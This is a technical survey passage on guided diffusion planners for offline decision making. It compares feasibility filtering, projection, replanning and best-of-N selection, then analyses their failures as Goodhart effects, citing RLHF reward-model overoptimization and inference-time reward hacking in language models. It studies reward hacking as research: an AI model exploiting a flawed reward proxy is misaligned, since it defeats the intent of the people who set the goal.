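*Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* gives more weight to plans whose states agree with a dynamics model, rather than applying a hard threshold. Raising the parameter λ favors agreement with the model over staying close to the original planner. But if the dynamics model doesn't represent a wall, even a large λ won't discourage plans that cross it. Weighting also only chooses among the sampled plans, so it can't produce a feasible plan if none was sampled.

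### Filtering synthetic plans

AdaptDiffuser uses inverse dynamics to improve the diffusion model's training data:

1. Diffuser generates synthetic plans with reward guidance.
2. An inverse model discards the planned actions and computes new ones from the states.
3. A transition function applies the new actions and gives the states that would actually follow.
4. A filter rejects plans whose states differ too much from these revised states.
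5. A second filter keeps the plans with high reward, calculated from the revised states and actions.
6. The diffusion model trains further on the remaining plans, and the process can repeat.

Step 3 needs a simulator or a learned dynamics model. A simulator gives the method information that a purely offline planner lacks. Bouvier and colleagues object that a learned inverse model may differ from the true one and let infeasible plans through. This is a serious concern if step 3 also uses a learned dynamics model. With an accurate simulator, though, a bad inverse model mainly causes the filter to reject good plans, because a wrong action rarely reproduces the planned state.

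The average score rose from Diffuser's 119.5 to 144.3 in Maze2D, with the large maze score rising from 123.0 to 167.9. The locomotion average rose from 77.5 to 83.4. On a new task in which a robot arm picks up blocks and places them at set locations, the score rose from 31.7 to 37.5 without new expert data for that task.

These results do not show how much the feasibility filter contributed, because Liang and colleagues varied the number of training rounds and the amount of data but did not test the method without the filter. In locomotion, they calculated the reward from the original plans because the planned and revised states were already very close. The gain there probably comes more from selecting high-reward plans than from removing infeasible ones.

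The benefit also does not extend to every task. In published scores that Lu and colleagues collected, AdaptDiffuser averaged 8.0 in AntMaze, below Diffuser's 13.3, and the two were almost equal in Kitchen. Filtering can only work if some generated plans are good enough to keep. Finding one high-quality locomotion plan by filtering took 2.4 to 15.7 hours on one GPU, depending on the dataset.

All the filtering happens during training, so planning takes no longer than with Diffuser, but nothing checks the new plans. If strong guidance pushes a plan through a wall, the agent will still try to follow it.

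### Projecting plans onto reachable states

DDAT changes each planned state to one the robot can reach. From the current state, it simulates the most extreme allowed actions, such as full torque in each direction. It treats the resulting states as the corners of a region and moves the planned next state to the nearest point inside. It then repeats this from that point. If the robot can move at most 1 unit, DDAT shortens a planned move of 3 units to 1.

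Replacing each planned state with the nearest reachable one can still produce a bad plan. In the wall example, the planned state at 0.5 becomes 0.2, where the robot touches the wall. If all the later planned states are beyond the wall, their nearest reachable states are also at the wall. The corrected plan is feasible, but the robot stays at the wall and never reaches its goal.

Bouvier and colleagues observed a related problem with the simulated hopper, whose corrected path drifted far from the planned one although a much closer feasible path existed. Their remedy minimizes the distance to a reference path as well as to the planned state. During planning, however, the published method uses the uncorrected plan as the reference, so the two distances are identical and adding the second changes nothing. The hopper did stay upright longer with the reference, but as the method is written, the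 gain must come from some other difference, such as when the corrections took place.

The region between the corners may also contain unreachable states. A robot facing a post may be able to reach points to the left and right of the post, but not the point halfway between them, inside it. Contact with the ground can cause the same problem. The number of corners grows quickly, from 8 for a robot with 3 controls to 4,096 for one with 12.

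Another version of DDAT avoids these regions. It generates both states and actions, simulates each planned action, and uses a small network to correct the action when the resulting state differs from the planned one. The final states come from the simulator, so they are feasible if the simulator is accurate. The table shows average survival rates when the robots followed the planned actions without feedback.

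| Robot | No projection | Nearest reachable state | Simulated planned action | Simulated corrected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50% | 67% | 13% | 72% |
| Walker | 58% | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| Cheetah | 87% | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| Quadcopter | 65% | 66% | 76% | 87% |

The hopper's 13% shows that feasible plans can still fail. Every state in those plans follows from the planned actions, but in many of the plans the hopper falls over. The correction network probably helps because it also uses the planned states, which describe successful hopping.

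Generating only actions would also guarantee feasibility, since any sequence of allowed actions leads to some real sequence of states. But Bouvier and colleagues got uneven results from this approach, with a survival rate of 99% for the cheetah and 25% for the hopper. *PC-Diffuser* argues that generating actions directly can bring back compounding errors and unstable training, so it keeps its planned positions.

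Projection also has to come late in sampling. When Bouvier and colleagues projected the hopper's plans at every denoising step, its survival rate was 27%, compared with 65% when they phased projection in at low noise and 63% when they projected only at the end. Early plans are mostly noise, so the nearest reachable state has little to do with the final plan. Training the diffusion model with projections did not help.

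On a real four-legged robot, DDAT succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts to walk 3 meters inside a corridor 1 meter wide, compared with 10 of 30 for a diffusion model without projection. The robot followed a fixed sequence of actions without replanning. This is encouraging, but each method's 30 attempts used only three generated plans, so they are not 30 independent tests of planning. DDAT also requires an accurate simulator. Bouvier and colleagues suggest learning one from data, but that would bring back errors outside the recorded data. None of these experiments used a return gradient, so it is unclear how well projection works on strongly guided plans.

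### Replanning after every step

Replanning corrects errors by starting each new plan from the state the robot actually reached. Suppose each step carries the robot 0.1 units too far to the right. After 32 steps of a fixed plan, it is 3.2 units off course. If it replans after every step, each new plan has only the latest 0.1 units to correct.

This works well if most first steps are good, because the agent never executes the rest of the plan. But a bad first step can repeat. When the robot hits the wall, it stays where it is, and the planner starts again from the same state. If each new plan has an independent 90% chance of going through the wall, the chance that ten in a row do so is 35%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance of ten in a row is 90%. Strong guidance can raise this probability, since every new plan follows the same return predictor. One good plan may not be enough, since the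 robot takes only its first step before planning again from almost the same place.

Lu and colleagues, who developed SAGE in 2026, warn that a planner that chooses the highest-rated of many plans can select a plan with an implausible first step, because the rating covers the long-term result.

Replanning is also slow. Decision Diffuser needed 1.26 seconds for each hopper action with 100 denoising steps. Ajay and colleagues reduced this to 0.48 seconds without loss of performance by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising it again with 40 steps. With 5 steps, each action took 0.06 seconds and performance fell by less than 20%. But with so little added noise, the new plan may keep the previous plan's route, and if that route went through a wall, the new one is likely to do so too.

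## Choosing among unguided samples

A planner can draw N unguided plans and execute the one with the highest predicted return, without following the return predictor's gradient. Lu and colleagues used N = 50 in their 2025 comparison. The method needs no guidance scale, and the predictor can train on clean recordings alone because it only scores finished plans. The planner must generate N − 1 extra plans per decision, but it can do so in parallel.

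Every candidate comes from the unguided model, so a misleading gradient cannot push a plan off the data manifold. But the unguided model still produces some infeasible plans. In the maze example from Feng and colleagues, 5 of 64 Diffuser plans contained impossible transitions. At that rate, 98% of batches of 50 would contain at least one infeasible plan. If the predictor's scores were unrelated to feasibility, the planner would execute an infeasible plan about 8% of the time. If the predictor overestimated the value of shortcuts through walls, the planner could choose one almost every time. The predictor can also overestimate the value of feasible plans.

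### How far selection can move the plans

The KL divergence makes it possible to compare selection with guidance. For a distribution q of executed plans and a distribution p of unguided plans, it is

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln(q(τ)/p(τ))]

The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. For selection, let u be the share of unguided plans that score lower than τ. The best of N plans then has density q(τ) = N·u^(N−1)·p(τ). The average of ln u over the selected plans is −1/N, so

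KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Ties between scores can only make this smaller. For N = 50 it is about 2.9 nats, however large the predicted returns are.

Exact guidance has no such limit. With a linear reward on a unit Gaussian, a guidance scale of α shifts the mean by α, which gives a KL divergence of α²/2 from the unguided distribution. A scale of 2.4 gives about the same divergence as picking the best of 50 samples. A scale of 6 gives 18 nats, and a planner would need about 180 million candidates to reach that by selection.

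The formula for q(τ) shows that selection can make a plan at most N times as likely. In the earlier one-number example, where x might be a robot's running speed, half of the plans guided at α = 4 had x above 4, but only 0.16% do when we choose the best of 50 unguided samples. The table shows the results of selection in the same example, where the true return is x − x²/4 and the predicted return is x − 1/4.

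| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Average predicted return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.99 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 4.13 | −0.44 |

Selecting among unguided samples exploits the same wrong predictor as guidance does, but more slowly. With 100,000 candidates, the planner does worse than if it executed a single random plan.

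The limit applies to each decision separately, so an agent that selects again at each of 1,000 steps can accumulate up to 2,900 nats over an episode. Each choice also determines the states from which the agent plans next.

### The winner's bias

Choosing the plan with the highest score favors plans whose value is overestimated, as taking the maximum does in Q-learning. Suppose the candidates' true values and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predicted value is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 50 standard normal draws averages 2.25, so the chosen plan's predicted value averages 2.25 × √2, or about 3.2. True value and error contribute equally to that average, so the plan's expected true value is only about 1.6.

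Selection is still worthwhile here because a random plan has an expected true value of 0, and choosing with a perfect predictor would raise that only to 2.25. Adding candidates would keep raising both the chosen plan's true value and the overestimate. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, the chosen plan would have a predicted value of 7.1 and a true value of 0.7.

True value can fall as the number of candidates grows if a few rare plans are badly overrated. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a predicted value of 10 and a true value of −10, while the predictor is exactly right about the others, whose values follow a standard normal distribution. The expected true value of the chosen plan is 1.42 with 10 candidates, 1.65 with 50, 1.32 with 100 and −5.1 with 1,000. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found the same pattern in synthetic tests that raised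 the scores of a few poor actions the original policy rarely took. The average score of the selected action kept rising with the number of candidates, but when the scores were wrong enough, its true value peaked and then declined.

### Rankings and gradients from the same predictor

Some prediction errors harm guidance much more than selection. An error that is the same for every candidate does not change their order. The ripple 0.01·sin(1000x) from the earlier example can change the predicted difference between two plans by at most 0.02, but it can change the slope by up to 10.

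In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested rankings and gradients from one frozen world model that predicts the result of an action sequence in a learned feature space. At each of 300 points in a simulated ant maze, they collected eight candidate action sequences from each of three sources. They executed every candidate from the same simulator state and compared its predicted distance from a subgoal with its achieved distance. In the table, optimism is the achieved distance minus the predicted distance. Choosing at random would find the best of eight candidates 12.5% of the time.

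| Source of candidates | Rank correlation | Found the best candidate | Achieved distance of the chosen candidate | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 gradient steps | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Samples from a goal-conditioned flow model | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The flow model turns noise into actions much like a diffusion model, and it receives the goal but no gradient from the world model. The large optimism after gradient search is clear evidence of exploitation. The correlation near zero is harder to interpret, because each of those eight candidates was already the best result of its own search from 100 starting points. If they were all about equally good, even an accurate model would have trouble ranking them. The chosen candidates also ended up only slightly farther from the subgoal than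 those from the flow model. Recorded actions were the easiest to rank but led to the worst results, because the search for similar states ignored the goal.

### Selection against guidance in diffusion planners

Lu and colleagues compared selection against both forms of guidance, changing only this component of their best planner. The table gives average scores, using each method's best spacing between planned states for the first three benchmarks. Adroit, the simulated hand, was tested at one spacing.

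| Benchmark | Selection from 50 | Classifier guidance | Classifier-free guidance | One unguided plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 163.6 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze | 83.2 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Kitchen | 83.8 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 64.5 |
| Adroit | 69.5 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 60.9 |

Selection did best overall, even though Lu and colleagues tuned the guided methods on each task. In Kitchen it was slightly behind classifier-free guidance, and the two tied at 83.8 when the plan contained every fourth state. Lu and colleagues tried classifier-guidance strengths from 0.001 to 10, and for classifier-free guidance they tuned both the strength and the requested return. They report that always requesting the maximum return could lead to unrealistic or unstable plans.

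They hypothesize that selection can beat guidance when the data contain many near-optimal trajectories. Selection can only choose a good plan if the model samples one. If 5% of samples are good enough, a batch of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are, the chance is 5%, and guidance toward rare high returns can help more. Near-optimal behavior was common in the recorded data for Maze2D and AntMaze and rare in Kitchen, which is consistent with the hypothesis. However, the AntMaze value distribution leaves out failed trajectories, which makes good data look more common than they are. The Adroit results fit the hypothesis loosely. Selection averaged 3.8 points more than classifier-free guidance on expert data and 0.2 points less on mixed data, but the lead on expert data comes from a single hammering task.

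Less value exploitation could also explain why selection did well, since choosing among only 50 candidates limits how much the planner can exploit the predictor's errors. But the experiments don't include predicted returns or counts of infeasible plans, so they can't separate exploitation from inexact guidance. Selection also had an easier prediction task than classifier guidance, because its predictor scored only clean plans. The planner's other settings may have favored selection, as they may have favored separate action generation. Selection also generated 50 plans for each one that a guided planner generated.

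Selection could hurt performance in these experiments too. In AntMaze, with plans that contained every fifth state, selection averaged 29.6, while a single unguided plan averaged 41.4, so the predictor's ranking must have been worse than a random choice.

### Adding more candidates

Sampling a moderate number of candidates often helps. *RAPiD* (2026), which distills diffusion planners into faster ones, reports average AntMaze scores of 3.9 for a single sample and 65.5 when the critic chooses among 32. A random choice among 32 scored about the same as a single sample, as expected, because a random member of a batch has the same distribution as a single draw.

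For robot actions, the gains from sampling more candidates level off early. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested 2 to 32 candidates on four simulated tasks. Average success was highest with 32, but only slightly higher than with 8 or 16. Choosing among 8 took 1.5 times as long as generating a single action, and choosing among 32 took 3.5 times as long.

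Selection can also fail with very few candidates. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) compared selection with gradient guidance on vision-language-action policies, using the same critics for both. The paper tried 4, 8 and 16 candidates and kept the best setting for each group of tasks. The table averages the success rates over four groups.

| Policy | No critic | Selection | Gradient guidance (QGF) | Learned guidance network |
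|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 67.9% | 68.4% | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 75.0% | 4.4% | 76.1% | 76.2% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse on MolmoAct2 to overoptimization, which also occurs when selecting among language model outputs. They say the critic was reliable only where its limited training data gave enough coverage. Choosing at random would have kept success near 75%, so the critic must have consistently scored bad actions above better ones.

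A modest shift in which actions are selected can cause near-total failure over repeated decisions. Suppose 5% of a policy's actions ruin the task and an episode has ten decisions. Without selection, the robot succeeds in 60% of episodes. If a critic chooses among 16 candidates at each decision and always scores a ruinous action highest when there is one, it will choose a ruinous action in 56% of decisions, and success falls to 0.03%.

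The MolmoAct2 result shows that selection is not always safer than gradient guidance. It is less clear why guidance by the same critic did no harm. The critic may have misranked widely separated actions but still given a useful direction near each one. The experiment used action sequences rather than planned states, so whole-plan selection might behave differently.

### When better candidates lead to a worse choice

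Improving the diffusion model does not necessarily improve the plan that the agent executes. Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, show this for simulated driving, where the planner proposes several trajectories and a selector picks one. To learn how good the rejected trajectories were, they restored the same simulator state and drove each candidate for 8 seconds without replanning. They then calculated the selector's regret:

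regret = E[score of the best candidate − score of the executed candidate]

A regret of zero means that the selector always found a best candidate. It does not mean that the candidates were good.

Pei and colleagues improved the training of the trajectory generator but kept a selector that they had trained by imitation.

| Measure | Original generator | Improved generator |
|---|---|---|
| Best available candidate | 90.33 | 91.36 |
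| Executed candidate | 89.82 | 89.64 |
| Regret | 0.51 | 1.72 |

The drop in the executed score is small, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.34 points, but it occurred in all five training runs. The selector also found the best candidate 6.8 percentage points less often. It may have misjudged the new kinds of trajectory, or the improved generator may have produced more weak candidates even as its best ones improved. In the second case, an equally accurate selector could still have done worse. The average quality of the candidates would help to distinguish these explanations.

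This ranking failure need not involve inflated values, because an imitation selector can rank a familiar-looking trajectory highly without predicting a high return for it. The result still shows that a selector has to be accurate on the candidates it receives, and changing the generator can make an accurate selector inaccurate.

Replacing the selector helped considerably. With a further improved generator held fixed, the imitation selector found the best candidate 56.4% of the time, with a regret of 2.50. A hand-designed cost function found it 68.9% of the time, with a regret of 1.82, and the full learned selector found it 86.6% of the time, with a regret of 0.62. Part of the gain came from first rejecting candidates that left the road or were about to hit something, then ranking the rest. This cut regret from 1.06 to 0.84 in one comparison. With the learned selector, the score in traffic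 that reacts to the car rose from 81.5 with one candidate to 86.5 with eight.

Critics can also rank the same candidates differently. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) compares several critics on fixed sets of diffusion-generated actions in a point maze. Selecting with a critic trained on action values improved the return by 0.012 over a random choice, while selecting with one based on cosine similarity between learned features gave almost no improvement. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *VGAS* that conservative training may compress the differences between nearly correct actions until selection can no longer distinguish them.

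### Weak guidance before selection

Some planners improve each candidate slightly before choosing one. Liu and colleagues apply a few gradient steps to every candidate, with a penalty for moving away from the original sample. They then choose the candidate with the lowest cost predicted by the world model, excluding the penalty.

With one ant-maze model and a fixed number of candidates, the success rate was 84.0% with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two, 91.3% with ten and 90.7% with twenty. Each figure comes from 150 episodes, so the initial gain is fairly secure, but the later decline could be chance. A separate test of gradient search shows why it makes sense to stop early. The first 10 steps reduced the achieved distance to the subgoal from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 steps it was 23.4, even though the predicted distance had kept falling.

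Even a few gradient steps can lower the success rate. On one version of a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, selecting among candidates without gradient steps succeeded every time, while using five gradient steps and fewer candidates succeeded 92% of the time. The smaller number of candidates probably doesn't explain the drop, because a single deterministic sample also succeeded every time.

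*Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) also combines selection with a small refinement and compares ways of choosing the proposal. On a task with several objects, success was 73.1% with one proposal, 74.0% with a random choice among four, and 89.5% with a softmax choice, which favors higher values but sometimes picks a lower one. A softmax choice is less exposed to the critic's errors than always taking the maximum. Taking the maximum still had the highest average success in four of the six comparisons, so the critic was apparently reliable enough to choose among up to eight proposals.

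When the same predictor both refines candidates and selects among them, the selection favors any candidates whose predicted values the gradient steps inflated more than others'. Selecting with a separately trained predictor would reduce this bias, provided that predictor did not make the same mistakes.

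## How far the failure is a case of Goodhart's law

Guidance and selection both optimize the predicted return, and optimizing it too hard can lower the return the agent achieves. Goodhart's law describes this pattern in general, and its popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

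### The four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four variants of the Goodhart effect, in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing options with a high proxy value therefore favors high noise as well as a high goal value. The goal still improves on average, but by less than the proxy does.

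In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches conditions where the observed relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line that fits a curve well only where the bend is too slight to notice. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, so that a proxy that is accurate throughout the observed range fails beyond it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention cuts the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the proxy without helping the students learn. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

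### Which failures fit

The table matches failures in planning to the closest variant.

| Failure | Closest variant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection picks a plan that the predictor overrates by chance | Regressional | Random error raises the score |
| Guidance moves plans to where the return predictor extrapolates badly | Extremal | The prediction was accurate only near the recordings |
| Guidance lowers the predicted restoration gap but not the real one | Extremal | The gap predictor has the same weakness |
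| Guidance improves a planned state but not the action that should produce it | Causal, loosely | The state no longer depends on the action |
| The sampler follows an inexact gradient | None | This happens even with the true return |
| An unguided plan crosses a wall | None | This is ordinary model error |
| An inverse dynamics model returns the wrong action for a feasible plan | None | The plan itself was sound |

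The straight-line predictor of running speed, which ignored falls, is almost a textbook case of a proxy that is too simple. If the recordings had contained no falls, but the robot always fell above some speed higher than any recorded, even a more flexible predictor could not have learned about those falls from the recordings.

The match with causal Goodhart is the least certain. In the recorded trajectories, a good next state is evidence of a good action, because the action produced it. Guidance can improve a state in the plan directly, without changing the action before it. But the denoiser then adjusts the action to match, at least while the noise is high, so the link between action and state is only partly broken.

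None of these failures is adversarial Goodhart, because the return predictor and the sampler have no goals of their own. Researchers describe some plans as adversarial examples, meaning inputs that exploit a network's errors, but these are cases of extremal Goodhart.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and suggests that Bayesian statistics can deal with the regressional kind. For a planner, this would mean shrinking each predicted return toward the average. If the noise is equally large for every plan, shrinking corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner executes the same plan.

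### Two stand-ins in one planner

Most discussions of Goodhart's law involve one proxy for one goal. A guided planner has two. The learned density p_θ stands in for feasibility, and the predicted return Ĵ stands in for reward. Janner and colleagues trained the two networks separately, so neither learns to correct the other's mistakes. Dividing the logarithm of the target distribution by α gives

Ĵ(τ) + (1/α) · log p_θ(τ)

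Raising α therefore makes the sampled plans depend less on the density and more on the return predictor. It can also turn a harmless error in the density into a serious one. Suppose one in 1,000 unguided plans goes through a wall, and the shortcut makes its predicted return 10 higher than every other plan's. Under exact guidance, the share of plans that go through the wall is 0.3% at α = 0.1, 13% at α = 0.5 and 96% at α = 1.

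Wall crossings at α = 0 are ordinary model error, but their increase at α = 1 is a Goodhart effect, because guidance has selected plans for which high density was a poor indicator of feasibility. The return predictor is not necessarily wrong, since it may have correctly predicted the return the shortcut would earn if there were no wall.

### Overoptimization curves for language models

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law come from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then optimize the language model against it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgments, optimized against each proxy,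 and measured how the gold model scored the results.

They expressed the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original:

```
Best of n samples:        R(d) = d · (a − b · d)
Reinforcement learning:   R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)
```

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning, then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

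Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, which they associate with b. If the proxy's error e were only independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, at a rate of Var(J)/(Var(J) + Var(e)). This kind of regressional Goodhart makes the gain smaller than predicted but cannot make it negative.

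The one-number running example follows the best-of-n formula exactly, although its plans come from guidance. At scale α the KL divergence is α²/2. Since d is the square root of that divergence, α = √2·d, and the gain in true return is d(√2 − d/2). This match depends on the example's Gaussian plans and quadratic return, so it isn't evidence that real planners follow the same formula.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

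### Reinforcement learning without a learned reward model

The rise and fall can occur without a neural network that extrapolates badly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized policies for proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, whose dynamics they knew exactly. The proxies ranged from close to the true reward to almost unrelated to it. As optimization increased, the true reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, a rate that depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled.

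Their explanation is geometric. How often a policy takes each action in each state defines a point inside a many-sided shape, and the return is a linear function of that point. At first, optimization can move the point in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. This also raises the true reward if the directions of fastest increase for the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When the point reaches a face of the shape, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

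This account does not cover the case where a guided planner fails by producing an infeasible plan. In it, every point in the shape corresponds to a policy that the agent can follow, so optimization never leaves the feasible set. A guided plan can leave that set, because the learned density only makes infeasible plans less likely.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping early, given a limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. The rule prevented every drop, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Choosing a very small α for a planner similarly loses the benefits of moderate guidance.

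### When a KL penalty fails

Exact guidance implies a KL penalty with weight 1/α, so the theory of such penalties applies to it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that such a penalty can fail when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². The chance of an error above one million is then one in a trillion. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average predicted reward, but the KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.00015 nats. A policy can therefore achieve a very high predicted reward while being almost identical to the original and no more useful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds an even worse result under similar conditions, with the proxy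 and the goal negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

If predicted returns were heavy-tailed, exact guidance would have no target distribution, because the average of exp(αĴ) over unguided plans would be infinite for every positive α. This can't strictly happen over a bounded range of plans, where a network's output is also bounded, but a few plans with very large predictions could still dominate the average.

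Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed overall. Anyone with a trained planner could run a similar check by sampling unguided plans and plotting their predicted returns, though unguided samples give little information about the most extreme plans.

Strong optimization can fail even when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but their proof requires the true reward to be unbounded and the error to be both light-tailed and independent of the true reward. In the running example, the error is light-tailed, but strong guidance still ruins the true return because the robot's speed determines both the return and the error.

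### Overoptimization at inference time

Guided planning applies optimization pressure at inference time, after training, and recent work on language models finds the same problem there. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of best-of-N sampling on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as N grows. Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers lets accuracy keep improving, and conservative value functions are meant to have a similar effect in planning. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that most search algorithms for language models try to maximize a given reward without allowing for its errors.

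In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimization increases or reverses exactly once. They use this result to find the best setting from a sample of true rewards, which a simulator could supply for a planner.

As stated, the theorem is too strong. Let u be the share of samples that score below a given answer, and suppose the answer's true reward is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰/2. The average true reward of the best of n is then

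n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(2(n + 100))

It rises to 0.534 at n = 3, falls to 0.313 at n = 54, and climbs back toward 0.5. The conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the predicted score increases. That may often be true, but a sweep that stops at the first decline could miss a later recovery.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to the picture. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and the gain in true reward is at most

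σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. Extra divergence is useless once K exceeds the logarithm, and doubling the data raises this limit by at most 0.7 nats. A law of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their language model experiments. A return predictor might do better, because the model assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the dataset, whereas similar plans often have similar returns.

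### The closest measurement in a planner

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested MPPI, the planner that averages many simulated action sequences. They centered the sequences on a policy that imitates recorded behavior and scored them with a reward model trained on preferences. A temperature setting controlled how strongly the planner favored high-scoring sequences. Planning used the true simulator, so errors in a dynamics model could not affect the results. The table shows the true return.

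| Task and labels | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, human labels | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, human labels | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 synthetic labels | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate, 2,000 synthetic labels | 977 | 319 |

With the true reward, harder search raised the cheetah's return from 884 to 980, so the learned reward must explain the drop in the first row. The hopper's return dropped from 575 to 396 even with the true reward, because the planner planned only 20 steps ahead and did not account for the hopper falling over later. A drop in return under stronger optimization is therefore not always a Goodhart effect, and identifying the cause requires a comparison with the true reward.

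Accuracy on held-out labels was a poor indicator of the failure, staying between 0.75 and 0.97 across the experiments. The safest remedy Bakshi and Bose tested limits the search according to how much the reward model's errors vary across the planner's own candidates. They estimated this variation from 100 ranked pairs. The remedy kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, but it limited the search too much where search would have helped.

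Within each task, the true return lay close to a single curve when plotted against the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weighted and unweighted candidates. But MPPI generates only actions, and the simulator computes the resulting states, so its plans are always feasible. The experiment therefore covers only one of the two proxies in a guided diffusion planner.

No one appears to have fitted such a curve to a diffusion planner. The subgoal planner DSP comes closest. It was tested at four guidance scales on each task, but the sweep includes neither the KL divergence nor a predicted return. Fitting one would require more scales and an estimate of the divergence.

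### The case for the Goodhart reading

A guided planner would be a convenient system for such an experiment. Raising α increases the optimization pressure without changing any network's weights, while reinforcement learning changes the language model throughout training. For exact guidance, there is also a simple rule for when the pressure becomes harmful:

d/dα E_α[J] = Cov_α(J, Ĵ)

Increasing the guidance scale raises the true return as long as, among the plans sampled at that scale, those with higher predicted returns also tend to have higher true returns. The true return starts to fall when the covariance between predicted and true returns becomes negative. Bakshi and Bose prove the same relation for MPPI's weights. The failure closely matches Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of Goodhart's law, because optimization breaks down the statistical relationship between proxy and goal.

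A simulator can measure the true return directly, whereas Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model because human labels were too expensive. They acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want.

Evidence also comes from guided diffusion outside planning. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) describes reward models that overestimate the reward of molecules far from their training data. Without a correction, guided sampling produced molecules that had inflated scores and were often unrealistic.

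### The case against it

On the planning benchmarks, the reward function is part of the task, so it may be exactly what the designers want. Only the prediction of total reward is wrong. This still counts as a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, but *Embedded Agency* discusses a harder problem, in which people do not know how to state what they want. Experiments with a correct reward function cannot show what happens in that case.

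Many planning failures are also easy to detect. A map shows when a plan crosses a wall, and a robot that falls earns little reward. This makes the failures less alarming than those of a language model whose answers only look good. But an offline planner often has no map or simulator when it chooses a plan, and plans that the value function overrates can still be feasible.

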